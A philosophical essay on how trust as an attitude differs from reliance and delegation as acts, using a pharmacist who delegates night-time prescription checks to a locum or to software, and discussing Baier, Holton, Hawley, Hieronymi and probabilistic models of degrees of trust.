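# Trust, reliance and delegation: why trust comes in degrees, why delegating does not, and how each occurs without the other

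## What trust, reliance and delegation mean

Trust is an attitude that one party, the trustor, holds toward another, the trustee, about something the trustee may do. Delegation is the trustor's act of leaving a task to the trustee. Trust can be stronger or weaker, but a task is either delegated or not. Economists, sociologists, philosophers and computer scientists often use the word "trust" for both, which makes it hard to ask how the attitude affects the act.

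A hospital pharmacist is finishing her shift. Doctors will keep prescribing through the night, and someone or something must check each prescription for a wrong dose or a dangerous combination before a nurse gives the drug. She can leave the checks to a locum, a temporary colleague whom an agency sent that afternoon, leave them to software that compares each prescription with the patient's record and raises an alert, or stay and do them herself. After watching the locum work for a while, she puts on her coat and tells the nurse in charge, "I trust him with it."

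Her sentence could express her opinion that the locum knows his drugs and will stay attentive until morning. It could announce her decision to leave the checks to him and go home. It could also describe what she is doing as she walks to the car park, with the checks now in his hands. All three usually go together, so nobody needs to ask which she meant. But she may have thought well of him long before she decided anything, and she may decide to go home but stay after all when a ward rings about an emergency.

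Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, describe trust as a mental state, consisting mainly of the beliefs that the trustee is able to do the task and will actually do it. The decision to delegate is a further step based on this state. They meant their model for software agents as well as people. Yet they use the word in two senses when they write that "the greater the perceived risk, the greater the needed trust in order to trust", where the first "trust" can only mean the attitude and the second can only mean the decision or the act. In a later book, quoted in Omicini and Ricci's *Coordination and Trust in MAS*, Castelfranchi and Falcone call it crucial to separate trust as a psychological attitude from trust as the decision and act of relying on someone.

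The word "trust" is most useful if it names only the attitude, and the decision and the act keep their own names. Ordinary speech gives some support for this. Kelsall (2024), in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, discusses an example from the philosophers Domenicucci and Holton about a cat called Tibby. "I trust you. You can look after Tibby" sounds natural, but "I rely on you. You can look after Tibby" does not. In the first version, trust is a reason for handing over the cat, which it could hardly be if trusting and handing over were the same thing.

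Many philosophers would object that trusting someone to do something includes relying on them to do it. On Katherine Hawley's definition, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it *and* to rely on her to meet that commitment. Kelsall sets out this definition in order to reject half of it. Noonan finds a similar assumption in the work of Paul Faulkner, for whom trusting a person in general is purely an attitude, but trusting a person to do a particular thing is a hybrid of attitude and action. Suppose the pharmacist thinks the locum excellent and stays only because she wants the overtime. The hybrid view then has the awkward result that she does not trust him to do the checks, though she would have no idea what to answer if he asked why not. The view also settles by definition part of the question of how far the attitude and the act go together.

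### Dependence, reliance and delegation

A person is dependent when an outcome that matters to her depends on what someone else does, whether or not she knows it. A patient asleep on the ward depends on the night's check even if he has never heard that hospitals make one. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish strong from weak dependence by how the trustor sees her own position. In strong dependence, she believes she needs the trustee, as the pharmacist would if she fell ill and no other pharmacist were in the building. In weak dependence, she believes she could manage alone but would do better with the trustee, as the pharmacist does on an ordinary evening when she is only tired.

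To rely on an event is to act or plan on the supposition that it will happen. A gardener who leaves her seedlings out overnight relies on there being no frost, even if she has doubts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, many philosophers follow Richard Holton in holding that reliance requires such a supposition but not certainty. Reliance doesn't have to be on a person, since people also rely on chairs and the weather. The sleeping patient depends on the check without relying on it, because none of his plans suppose that anyone will make it.

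Delegation is leaving a task, or part of one's own plan, to someone else. For example, a man hosting a dinner cooks the food himself and leaves the wine to his brother. He also relies on his brother, because he plans the evening assuming there will be wine. Delegation is therefore one form of reliance, but there are others. A traveller who sets her alarm to catch a train listed for eight o'clock relies on the timetable, but she has not delegated a task to it, because a timetable does not carry out tasks.

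Castelfranchi and Falcone count more cases as delegation. In their account, a trustor is "delegating" part of her plan whenever she relies on a trustee's action that is useful to her. Boarding the train would then be a delegation to the driver, which seems reasonable, since he carries out the part of her plan that gets her to the next city. Their definition would not cover the timetable, or the frost that the gardener hopes won't come.

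The pharmacist can trust the software in what Faulkner's *Testimony and Trust* calls the predictive sense, in which one relies on the ice to hold and believes that it will. People use the word this way when they say that they trust the car to start, and Faulkner accepts the use as proper. The attitude here is the belief, which the pharmacist can hold about a program as easily as about a person. Castelfranchi and Falcone likewise require goals and beliefs of the trustor but not of the trustee. Some philosophers, however, reserve trust for beings with a will. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, holds that one can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, natural or artificial. Whether trust in a person involves more than such a belief, such as a readiness to feel betrayed, is a separate question.

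### Trusting someone to do something

People sometimes say simply that they trust a person, but when someone is about to hand over a task, trust has three parts: A trusts B to do X. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a neighbour whom one trusts to water the plants during a holiday but not to look after one's daughter. These attitudes are consistent because they rest on evaluations of different abilities. Watering plants mainly takes remembering to do it, while looking after a child takes judgement, patience and calm in an emergency. How strongly one trusts the neighbour with one task is therefore poor evidence of how strongly one trusts them with the other.

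If a neighbour lets the plants die because she can't be bothered to come round, that is still some evidence against trusting her with the daughter. Competence tends to be specific to a task, whereas carelessness and bad faith carry over to other tasks. So the pharmacist may reasonably expect a locum she has seen be conscientious to be conscientious on the night shift too. But if half the night's prescriptions are for newborns, she can't rely on his knowledge of adult doses. The software's strengths and weaknesses follow a stranger pattern. It may be superb at catching a dose ten times too large and useless at noticing that a doctor has opened the wrong patient's record and prescribed a sensible drug for somebody else. The pharmacist can't usefully say whether she trusts the software without naming the task.

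Philosophers fill the third place in the trust relation differently. Annette Baier has A trusting B *with* some valued thing, and others have A trusting B within a domain, such as money or medicine. They also dispute whether the three-place form is basic. Most think it is, and that trusting someone in general builds up from trusting her with particular things. Faulkner disagrees, because an infant trusts its mother without any thought of a task. Domenicucci and Holton compare trust with love. Hardly anyone would explain Antony's love for Cleopatra as loving her *for* this or that, and trust may be no different. The infant is a good example, and trust may begin that way, but people always delegate something in particular. The pharmacist hands over the night's checks, not her general welfare, so the trust that bears on her choice is trust in someone to do those checks.

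### The four combinations

Castelfranchi and Falcone call trust "the mental counter-part of delegation". The phrase fits a pharmacist who thinks well of a locum and leaves them in charge, but it would be misleading if read to mean that trust and delegation always occur together. In everyday life, people also trust without delegating, delegate without trusting, and do neither.

| | The trustor delegates | The trustor does not delegate |
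|---|---|---|
| **Trust present** | A woman trusts her neighbour to water the plants and leaves her the key. | Sarah trusts two friends equally to mind her cat. She asks Tom, who lives on her street, and not Anna, who lives in the next town. |
| **Trust absent** | A driver breaks down near a village whose one garage has a poor name, and leaves the car there. | A man thinks his friend no good at wiring and keeps him away from the fuse box. |

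The example of Sarah and her cat comes from Kelsall, and the case in the cell is Anna's. Sarah thinks Anna is as able and willing as Tom and would have asked her if Tom had been away, but passes her over for a reason unrelated to Anna's character. The driver at the garage is in the reverse position. She hands the mechanic her keys because her car will not move, and doing so does not improve her opinion of him.

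The pharmacist could be in any of the four cells, and an observer who saw only whether she went home could identify the column but not the row. How much trust would justify her going home depends on how serious a missed error would be and on what else she could do.

### Low trust, distrust and no view

"Trust absent" is a loose label, because it covers three different states of mind.

Suppose the pharmacist has watched the locum all afternoon and found that he is slow with children's doses and tends to lose his place when the phone rings. She expects he would miss something before morning. Her trust in him is low, meaning that she has a definite, unfavourable view of how he would do at this task, though she holds nothing against him.

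Suppose instead that he told her he had checked a chart, but she believes he never opened it. Now she distrusts him. D'Cruz writes in *Trust and Distrust* that distrust typically brings insecurity, cynicism, contempt or fear, and that calling someone untrustworthy impugns his character. So if she turns out to have distrusted him wrongly, perhaps because the chart was on paper and he had read it at the bedside, she owes him an apology, which she ordinarily wouldn't owe for merely underrating his speed.

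Or suppose that he walked in as she was leaving and she knows only his name. Then she neither trusts nor distrusts him. D'Cruz says the same of his own colleagues when it comes to financial planning. Logicians would call trust and distrust contraries, because they cannot both hold of the same person on the same matter, but both can fail to hold.

Faulkner has challenged this last point. He argues that when two people have taken trust for granted, its loss leaves distrust rather than a neutral gap. D'Cruz replies that this describes the loss of trust and doesn't apply to the many cases in which there was never any trust to lose. He also gives a case in which trust is lost and no distrust follows. Suppose we learn that a person with a fine record of reliability had no feasible option except to be reliable. The record no longer counts as evidence, so our confidence has lost its basis, but we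 have learned nothing bad about the person. This seems right, and Faulkner's remark is probably best read as a claim about close relationships that go wrong.

The border between low trust and distrust is harder to draw. D'Cruz imagines a newly qualified lawyer who begs to represent his uncle in a difficult case. The uncle does not doubt his nephew's devotion but refuses because he is inexperienced, which looks like low trust. If the uncle suspects that his nephew wants the case to launch his practice, he distrusts him. And if he thinks that lawyers have a professional duty to know the limits of their skill, and that his nephew is ignoring it, his doubt about the nephew's competence has become a complaint about how he is behaving. Distrust also spreads more readily than trust. Someone who distrusts a man's offer to do the wiring may suspect that he does not know the limits of his skill, and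 so doubt his plumbing too. The distinction between low trust and distrust hardly arises for checking software, since a program has no character to criticize. The pharmacist can think poorly of the program or know nothing about it, and "distrust" is usually just a strong word for thinking poorly of it.

The three states are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. If the pharmacist has no view of the locum, calling the last hospital where he worked may help her form one. If she has low trust in him for children's doses, she can give him the adult wards or train him. If she distrusts him because of the chart he said he had checked, these steps do little. Asking him to explain himself also helps less than it would with an honest colleague, because she doubts his word.

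## What trust adds to reliance, and why only reliance can be chosen for its benefits

If the locum sleeps through the night instead of checking the prescriptions, the pharmacist will hold it against him. If the software crashes, she may be just as angry, though there will be nobody for her to forgive. Many philosophers think this difference shows what trust adds to reliance, and most of them start from a contrast Annette Baier drew in 1986. People are disappointed when something they merely relied on fails, but they may also feel betrayed, or at least let down, when someone they trusted fails them.

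Baier's example is the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours set their clocks by them. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, and perhaps late. But he would not have let them down, because he walked for his own purposes and had never agreed to keep time for them. If he had agreed to knock on a neighbour's window at half past three, she could have complained when he didn't come.

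"Betrayal" is a strong word for a missed knock on the window. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, admits that it sounds exaggerated in small matters, but she thinks that even there disappointed trust differs from disappointed reliance. Other writers don't draw this distinction. On what Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views (described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), we trust people whenever we think the risk of relying on them is low, whatever their motives. Trust in this sense may be all the pharmacist needs when she is deciding whether to go home, but it doesn't explain why Kant's neighbour could reproach him for missing the knock but not for missing his walk.

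### Goodwill and the trickster

On Baier's account, to trust a person is to rely on her goodwill, rather than on her habits, fear or self-interest. Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his habits. A comedian relies on his audience to laugh and a blackmailer relies on his victim's fear, but neither trusts the people he relies on.

But a confidence trickster also relies on goodwill. In *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, Cogley gives the example of Bernard Madoff, the New York financier whose investment business was a fraud. Madoff tells a woman that he has raised most of the capital for an excellent deal and needs her money to complete it, and he begs her to help him and his other investors. His plan depends on her kindness. If she refuses, he will shrug and look for someone else. If he complained that she had betrayed him, we would think him absurd. He relies on her goodwill without trusting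 her, so trust must involve more than relying on goodwill.

Jones once proposed a further condition, that a trustor also expects the other person to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. This explains why we can find someone's trust unwelcome, since we may not want them to count on us even if we don't mind them thinking us kind. But it doesn't exclude Madoff, because his whole pitch to the woman is that he is counting on her, and he fully expects that to move her.

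### The participant stance

Richard Holton argued in 1994 that to trust someone is to rely on her from what he calls the participant stance, which means treating her as a person who is responsible for what she does. Resentment, forgiveness and gratitude make sense from this stance, and the philosopher P. F. Strawson had pointed out that we have these reactions to people but not to objects. For Holton, trust also brings a readiness to feel betrayed. When the pharmacist relies on the locum in this way, she regards him as answerable for the night's checks, which is not how she regards the software.

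Whether Holton's account excludes the trickster depends on what taking the stance involves. Hieronymi tentatively suggests that we form expectations of people we trust in much the same way as we form expectations of our own intended actions. Suppose I intend to go to a lecture at noon. I normally expect to be there because of my reasons for going, which are that the topic looks interesting and the speaker is a friend. I don't predict it by observing that I have the intention, as a psychologist studying me might. Similarly, when we trust people, we think about their reasons, especially the reason that we are counting on them, and assume in the background that they are competent and well disposed.

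Cogley replies that we often think about people's reasons for acting without trusting those people. When he reaches a four-way stop before another driver, he relies on her to let him go first because he believes she wants to avoid an accident and a fine. If she pulls out anyway, he may be angry, but he has no cause to feel betrayed. Cogley then imagines that the city has hired him to ask drivers why they stop, and that on his way home he meets one of the drivers he interviewed at a crossroads. Even though she has told him her reasons, he still merely relies on her.

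Madoff also knows much about his victim's reasons. She is careful with money but takes an occasional risk, she tends to like friends of her friends, and his list of clients impresses her. If the participant stance consists in attending to someone's reasons, Madoff takes it while he defrauds her. Cogley concludes that the stance does not solve the trickster problem.

This is a good argument against the idea that attending to a person's reasons is enough for trust. It less clearly refutes Hieronymi, who had noticed that a trickster can treat even a person's trustworthiness as mere evidence of what that person will do. She thinks trust means drawing on the other's reasons in something like the way one draws on one's own, and Madoff seems only to be collecting evidence. But she calls this a sketch, and she explains it mostly by analogy with one's own intentions. Holton could say more simply that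 Madoff hasn't taken the stance because he isn't ready to feel betrayed. That gives the right verdict but doesn't explain it, since the readiness to feel betrayed was what needed explaining.

### Commitment

Katherine Hawley objected to Holton's account with an example in which her partner comes to rely on her to cook dinner every night. He takes the participant stance toward her, as people who live together generally do. But he knows she would hate dinner to become a matter of trust between them, and he has no ground for feeling betrayed if she doesn't cook one evening. Hawley's 2014 definition of trust requires both reliance and the belief that the other person has a commitment to act. Her partner relies on her but doesn't believe she has a commitment to cook.

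Hawley understands commitments broadly. A promise can create one, but so can a job, and people can have commitments they don't want. The commitment can also be to someone other than the trustor. For example, a mother can trust her daughter's friend to keep his promise to drive the daughter home. It is enough for her to believe that he has the commitment and will do what it requires, even if she doesn't believe he will do it *because* he promised.

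Kant had made no commitment to take his walk, though he would have had one to give the knock. Madoff's victim has not committed herself to investing, so on Hawley's account Madoff merely relies on her. The case is harder if she has already promised to send the money on Friday. Madoff may then believe that she has a commitment and rely on her to meet it, which is all that Hawley's definition requires for trust. Perhaps we should accept that he trusts her, since it is not very odd to say that a crook trusts an honest woman to keep her word. Anyone who still thinks that Madoff could not justly feel betrayed may prefer Cogley's own solution. Cogley says that people who trust someone believe that person *owes* them goodwill, as friends and spouses owe it to each other, and Madoff knows that his victim owes him none.

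Cogley's condition makes trust rarer than ordinary speech suggests. A customer whose dry cleaner returns a shirt with a tear in it feels angry and disappointed, but Cogley doubts that this customer trusted the cleaner in the sense connected with betrayal. His theory allows for trust between doctor and patient if goodwill is part of what doctors owe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a different objection, which Andrew Kirton raised against Hawley's account. An enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk was struggling in the water while the officers sat in lifeboats. Navy rescuers had a commitment to save officers first. The sailor trusted them to ignore it, and felt betrayed when they kept to it. Hawley might answer that rescuers have a more basic commitment to save whoever is drowning, and that the sailor trusted them to honour that one. But if she can always find a further commitment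 to fit a difficult case, her account will be hard to test.

For delegated work, commitment seems the most useful of these ideas. The locum accepted the shift, so he is committed to doing the checks, even if he has little goodwill toward a pharmacist he met that afternoon. If he skips them, she can feel let down without having thought that he liked her.

### An argument from reasons

Baier, Holton and Hawley all describe trust as reliance of a special kind, or as reliance together with something else. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* (2017) raises a difficulty for this whole approach, which concerns the reasons for which people trust and rely. In steps, the argument is:

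1. We rely on people for reasons that show relying on them to be worthwhile.
2. We do not trust people for reasons that show trusting them to be worthwhile.
3. So trust is not reliance.

Suppose a traveller is waiting at a railway station with a suitcase of old clothes. A psychologist running an experiment offers her £500 to rely on the stranger on the next bench to guard it for ten minutes. She can easily earn the money by asking the stranger to watch the case and going to buy a coffee, without making any other arrangement for its safety. She may think there is an even chance that he will steal it, but £500 is worth far more to her than the clothes.

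Now suppose the psychologist offers her £500 to *trust* the stranger to guard the suitcase. She can ask him to watch it and walk off as before. But if she still thinks there's an even chance that the case will be gone when she returns, she hasn't done what the psychologist is paying for. Wanting the money doesn't help, because the offer has no bearing on whether the stranger is honest. She could try indirectly, by talking to him. She might learn that he is a nurse on his way home to the village where her sister lives, and come to trust him. The £500 would be her reason for starting the conversation, but she would trust him because of what she learned about him.

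Whether the premise about reliance is true depends on how reliance is defined. If relying on someone is acting or planning on the supposition that he will do something, people can do it for money, as they can most things. Cogley, however, defines reliance as a mental attitude, marked by an expectation that something will happen. Expectations are no easier to buy than trust, so on his definition the premise is false. But his definition also makes it hard to describe the traveller, who is surely relying on the man she leaves her suitcase with, even though she has no settled expectation of finding it again.

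The premises rule out the view that trust is a kind of reliance, because any reason for which one could rely in that way would then be a reason for which one could trust. They do not rule out Hawley's view that trust has two parts, a belief and an act of relying. The psychologist's money could lead the traveller to rely without producing the belief, and on Hawley's view the traveller would then have half of what trust requires. The argument does establish that the reasons for which one can rely differ from those for which one can believe, so even someone who calls the combination "trust" has to consider the two separately.

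*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* proposes separating trust from reliance altogether. On this view, reliance consists in action, while trust consists in belief held from the participant stance and can plausibly be seen as the grounds for reliance. So when the pharmacist goes home and leaves the checks to the locum, her trust in him is her reason for relying on him but is not part of the reliance itself.

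### Reasons for trusting and reasons for acting

Hieronymi denies that the value of trust, or a requirement to trust, is ever the reason for which one person trusts another to do something. This premise may seem false to experience, since people say that they trust their friends because friendship requires it, or trust a new colleague because a team can't work otherwise. She agrees that these considerations can show that trust is valuable or even required.

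Hieronymi's argument starts from belief. To believe something is to have settled whether it is true, and one can settle that question only by considerations one takes to bear on it. If I become convinced that believing my husband is at the office would be good for my marriage, I have settled only whether the belief would be good to have. I may want the belief and look for something that would produce it, but I don't yet believe that he is at the office. In the same way, Hieronymi says, someone who becomes convinced that trust would be useful ends up with a belief *about* trust, a desire to trust, or an intention to act as a trusting person would.

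A parent may lend a teenager the car both to avoid another drive to the football field and to build a more trusting relationship. Avoiding the drive is a reason to hand over the keys, but it would be odd to call it a reason to trust the teenager to drive carefully. Hieronymi thinks the same is true of building the relationship, although that is easier to mistake for a reason to trust because describing it involves the word "trust". Any reasons the parent has for trusting the teenager concern the teenager, such as her careful driving last month.

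Hieronymi therefore recommends what she calls a purist's notion of trust, on which I trust someone to do something only to the extent that their trustworthiness leads me to believe they will do it. She admits that people also use a more liberal notion, on which I trust to the extent that I risk betrayal. If I tell someone a secret that could ruin me, and I think they will probably repeat it, I trust them a great deal in the liberal sense and hardly at all in the purist's. Both notions are intelligible, but the liberal one conflates how much I risk with what I think of the person who could betray me.

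Hieronymi compares two tellings of the same secret to show that the purist's notion is more than a stipulation. In the first, I am sure you will keep it, while in the second I have doubts but tell you because I think friends ought to trust one another. Both times you repeat the secret, in the same circumstances and for the same reasons. If I was sure of you, you have broken my faith in you as well as given away my secret, whereas if I had doubts, I can console myself that I never fully believed in you and chose to take the risk. And if you had kept the secret but learned of my doubts, you might well have felt somewhat distrusted, even though I had told you everything.

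She also notices that people try to protect themselves from betrayal by telling themselves in advance that the other person will probably fail them. This usually doesn't work, because wanting to be safe from betrayal is no evidence that the other person will fail. The wish can't produce that belief, just as the traveller's wish for £500 couldn't produce trust.

Some philosophers who reject the purist's notion think that trust is a feeling, not a belief. Jones describes it as an attitude of optimism about the other person, and compares it with hope. Cogley objects that we can hope a person will do something without trusting her to do it. But even if Jones is right, it doesn't follow that we can trust for the sake of the benefits, since it is no easier to become optimistic about someone for £500 than to believe something for £500. Hieronymi adds a more general reason for doubting that trust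 is voluntary. If people could trust whenever it seemed worthwhile, they could trust insincerely, as they can pay compliments insincerely. But it's hard to make sense of someone who really does trust insincerely, rather than just pretending to trust.

### Deciding to trust

Holton's best-known example challenges the claim that only reliance can be chosen for its benefits. In a game sometimes played in drama classes, one student stands in the middle of a circle with her eyes closed while the others spin her round until she loses her bearings. She must then let herself fall backwards for the others to catch. Before she falls, she weighs up whether to do it, and Holton says that this feels like deciding whether to trust. He thinks we should take the feeling at face value and accept that she may decide to trust the others even though she is very uncertain that they will catch her.

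Hieronymi replies that two different things could be happening at that moment. The student may ask herself whether she believes that her classmates will catch her, and find that she does. She is then making up her mind about a question of fact. If she is still frightened as she falls, she will regard the fear as irrational, and she may calm herself by remembering that people play this game all the time. Alternatively, she may find that she cannot answer the question, and decide to fall while still in doubt because she wants to build up the group or would be ashamed to refuse. Her fear is then reasonable, and she has to tell herself why the fall is worth the risk. Hieronymi calls the second case *entrusting*. The student can entrust her body to the others for any reason that makes it worth doing.

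The disagreement between Holton and Hieronymi seems to be about more than a word, although Holton could keep "trust" for the decision to fall and grant that the belief is something further. Hieronymi uses a dinner appointment to show that entrusting falls short of trust. You and I have agreed to meet at a restaurant. During the day you hear that all my friends are celebrating at my favourite restaurant instead, and you begin to doubt that I will come. You decide to go and wait anyway. When I arrive and you tell me this, I am unlikely to thank you for deciding to trust me, and more likely to mind that you doubted me. If I had stood you up several times before, I might be grateful that you came, but only because I could expect no more than that.

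Cases in which someone asks you to take her word are even harder for Holton. An accused friend says she is innocent and asks you to trust her. You could give her the benefit of the doubt and act as if she were innocent, but she wants you to believe her. Holton thinks you can decide to trust her to speak truthfully, and that belief in her innocence will then follow without a further decision. Hieronymi replies that you would know this belief came from a process unconnected with its truth, and so would have reason to give it up. Believing her while in doubt seems impossible, unlike letting yourself fall while in doubt.

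So the student in the circle makes an important decision, but it is a decision about what to do. Cogley makes a similar point about a wife whose husband has been unfaithful. She might stop checking up on him when he travels because she believes his promises, or because constant checking would make it impossible to keep up a brave face for the children. The change could look the same to her husband either way, but in the second case she is gambling on his behaviour without trusting him.

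Baier might have agreed that trust cannot be chosen for its benefits, although some of her readers took her to mean otherwise. She had described trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability" to another's possible ill will. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) explained that she did not mean a voluntary act of acceptance, such as accepting an offer of marriage, and that a person can trust without having imagined the possible betrayal.

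### Trusting someone to make her trustworthy

Parents sometimes leave a teenager in charge of the house for a weekend even though they suspect she will throw a party. They hope being left in charge will eventually make her more responsible. Philosophers call this *therapeutic trust*, and it looks like trust chosen for the sake of a benefit, her improvement.

On Hieronymi's account, the parents have entrusted the house to her, and their hope for her character is a reason to do so but not a reason to believe that there will be no party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that therapeutic trust is also unusual because its failure is more likely to leave the parents disappointed than betrayed. They may well be furious if she throws a party, but they knew that she might. Since Baier identified trust by the possibility of betrayal, therapeutic trust is at best an unusual case of it.

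A stronger version of the example draws on some philosophers' view that a trustworthy person treats others' counting on her as a reason to do what they are counting on her to do. If the teenager is at all like this, leaving her in charge will itself make her more likely to behave well. The parents might then reason that she will behave well *if* they leave her the house, and so, once they have decided to leave it, come to believe that she will. Their decision would have given them a reason to trust her.

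But the parents' reason for trusting their daughter would still be evidence about her, not the benefit of trusting her. Perhaps she acted responsibly when they left her in charge of her brother. Without such evidence, improving her character would be just as valuable, but that value would not entitle them to any belief about the weekend. The example does show that act and attitude can influence each other. Parents who wait until they fully trust a child before leaving her in charge of anything may wait a long time, because they are denying her the chance to earn that trust.

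The method can also backfire if the daughter sees that her parents doubt her. She may think the doubts fair and set out to prove them wrong, but Hieronymi points out that a person who thinks them unfair may resent the exercise as high-handed. In either case, she is responding to what her parents think of her as well as to having the keys.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

The pharmacist can believe that the software will catch a wrong dose. Whether she can trust it in the richer sense, which involves the possibility of betrayal, depends on which account of that sense is right, but the software doesn't easily fit any of them. It has no goodwill for her to rely on. People shout at computers but don't seriously expect an apology, which suggests that they haven't taken the participant stance. The commitment account is harder to rule out, since Hawley allows that a role can confer a commitment,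 and checking prescriptions is what the software is for. But a kettle is for boiling water, and one that fails to boil is defective without having broken a commitment.

The company that sold the hospital the software has commitments, and so do the engineers who maintain it. If the company knew that the program missed certain overdoses but kept quiet about it, the pharmacist could rightly feel betrayed by the company, though not by the program. Some of what people call trust in a machine is probably trust in whoever made it or looks after it.

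Other philosophers have written about trust in robots without treating it as a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would accept talk of trusting robots as coherent only if such trust shares important features with trust between people. Trust in some machines might meet this condition. A program that accepts a task in conversation, says it will finish by midnight and later explains its errors behaves in some ways like a person who has made a commitment. One could argue that it has made one, or that it only produces the words people use to make one. Which is right depends on what making a commitment requires and whether the program meets those requirements.

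The pharmacist can distinguish her opinion of the software from her use of it without settling whether machines can be trusted in the richer sense. Even if none can, the hospital's director can order her to leave the night's checks to the software from Monday, and she can obey. But she can't believe, just because he orders her to, that it will detect when a doctor has opened the wrong patient's record. To convince her, he would have to show her test results or let her watch it work. If some machines can make commitments, she would also need reason to think that this one had made any, and his order wouldn't give her that reason.

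## What a degree of trust measures

Good test results would probably make the pharmacist trust the software more. She may also trust the locum more than the software, or trust him a little less after he misreads a chart. People make such comparisons easily, but it is less obvious what they are comparing. It could be how likely the trustor thinks the trustee is to succeed, the beliefs about the trustee on which she bases that estimate, or how closely she plans to check the work.

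### A probability of performance

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave the simplest answer in 1988, defining trust as "a particular level of subjective probability" that a person or group will perform a particular action (quoted in Cohen 2014, *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*). A subjective probability measures how strongly someone expects something to happen, from 0 if she is sure it won't to 1 if she is sure it will. If the pharmacist thinks 70 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 when the locum completes the night's checks, her probability that the locum will complete them is 0.7.

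This account fits most of what people say about trusting more or less. Trust grows as the probability rises, and because the same scale applies to people and machines, the pharmacist trusts the locum more than the software if she gives him the higher probability. She can also weigh the probability against what she stands to gain or lose, which she will need to do when she decides whether to go home.

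But the second half of Gambetta's definition changes its meaning. He writes that when we say we trust someone, we implicitly mean that the probability is "high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of cooperation with him". On the first half of the definition, the pharmacist has some degree of trust in everybody, even if it is only 0.05 in a man she knows to be a liar. On the second half, she trusts only people whose probability is high enough for her to act on. The first half describes an attitude, while the second involves a decision, because how high the probability must be depends on what she might lose.

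A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose the pharmacist has worked with one locum for fifty nights, and he completed the checks on thirty-five. She puts the probability that he will complete them on a given night at 0.7. She gives the same figure for a stranger, because most of the agency's people are decent. One bad night should hardly change her opinion of the man she knows, but it could halve her figure for the stranger. If she knew only the stranger's name, she would ordinarily say she has no view of him, though she could still give a number if pressed.

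### Beliefs about opportunity, ability and willingness

Castelfranchi and Falcone think the probability comes at the end of a longer story. In their model, the degree of trust depends on how credible the trustor finds her beliefs about the trustee's ability and willingness, and a third belief, that he will have the opportunity to do the task. When the trustee is a person, they divide the belief about willingness into a belief that he intends to do the task and a belief that he will persist. They then multiply:

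degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

willingness = intention × persistence

Suppose the pharmacist puts the locum's opportunity at 0.90, because the records system might crash or an emergency might take him away from his desk. She puts his ability at 0.95. She gives 0.90 to his intending to check every prescription and another 0.90 to his keeping it up until morning. His willingness is then 0.81, and her degree of trust is

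0.90 × 0.95 × (0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.69

Each of these beliefs looks strong, but together they imply that the night will go wrong almost one time in three. The average of the four figures, 0.91, would be far too high an estimate, because a good night requires all four things. The formula also shows where improvement would help most. Becoming certain of his opportunity would raise the result to 0.77, compared with only 0.73 if she became certain of his ability.

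The second figure, 0.77, also measures her trust in the locum himself, as opposed to her trust that the checks will get done, because a crashed records system is not a fault in him. Castelfranchi and Falcone call trust based on the trustee's own powers "internal", and give the example of someone who says he trusts a person completely but the task is impossible. Gambetta's definition leaves unclear which of the two figures counts as the degree of trust.

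Multiplying is correct only if the four beliefs are independent, meaning that learning one was true would not change how likely the pharmacist thinks the others are. Castelfranchi and Falcone assume independence, but they also give a reason to doubt it when they point out that trusting someone's abilities includes trusting him to notice and react to external problems. If the records system crashes, a capable locum may telephone the wards and work from paper charts, so his ability makes up for some of the missing opportunity.

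The beliefs can also depend on a common cause. Perhaps all the pharmacist's doubts depend on whether the locum is a serious professional. If he is, he will do everything well, and if he isn't, several things will go wrong on the same night. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the chance of a good night is 0.90, the lowest of her four figures. If no two failures ever coincide, it is 0.65. The product, 0.69, is close to the bottom of this range, so a pharmacist who multiplies out of habit may trust people less than her beliefs warrant.

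In *Transitivity in Trust*, Falcone and Castelfranchi replace the product with a more general function, which requires only that trust moves in the same direction as the credibility of each belief. They still set aside possible interference between the components. The general version is harder to refute but less informative. It implies that training the locum will not lower the pharmacist's trust, but she can't use it to work out whether that trust is 0.69 or 0.85.

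If the credibilities are probabilities, their product is a probability too. Castelfranchi and Falcone accept that trust implies a subjective probability, but unlike Gambetta they think it is more than that. The difference matters when one person tries to adopt another's trust. Suppose a pharmacist at a hospital across town says that she would give the locum 0.95. Her opinion of his ability is useful if she is a good judge of pharmacists. (Falcone and Castelfranchi give the example of a patient who trusts his doctor's medicine but has no reason to trust her choice of mechanic.) Even then, her opinion of his willingness may not hold for someone else. He may not work as hard for a stranger if he worked hard for her because they are old friends, but he probably will if he did it for the agency's money, and the figure of 0.95 doesn't show which was the case.

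### Is the word "trust" redundant?

The economist Oliver Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, objected that if trust is a calculated probability, we don't need the word "trust". One of his examples is a loan that the sociologist James Coleman had discussed. A Norwegian shipowner needed to pay an Amsterdam yard for repairs. He telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London, and the manager of its Norwegian department agreed to lend him £200,000 without a contract or any other paperwork.

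Coleman said that the manager trusted the shipowner, but he also explained the loan as a bet on favourable odds. Williamson improved the explanation by observing that Hambros knew more about the shipowner than other lenders did and had the best prospect of future business. He thought this fully explained the loan. Saying that the manager also trusted the shipowner adds nothing about why he lent, and may wrongly suggest that he had a warmer motive than calculation.

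Cohen thinks this objection succeeds against Gambetta and Coleman, and extends it. Suppose the manager had no financial information and simply liked the sound of the shipowner's voice. On their definitions, his trust would still be just a favourable expectation about a risk, even if he formed it without calculating, so the word "trust" would be as redundant as before. Cohen adds that much management research uses definitions of this kind.

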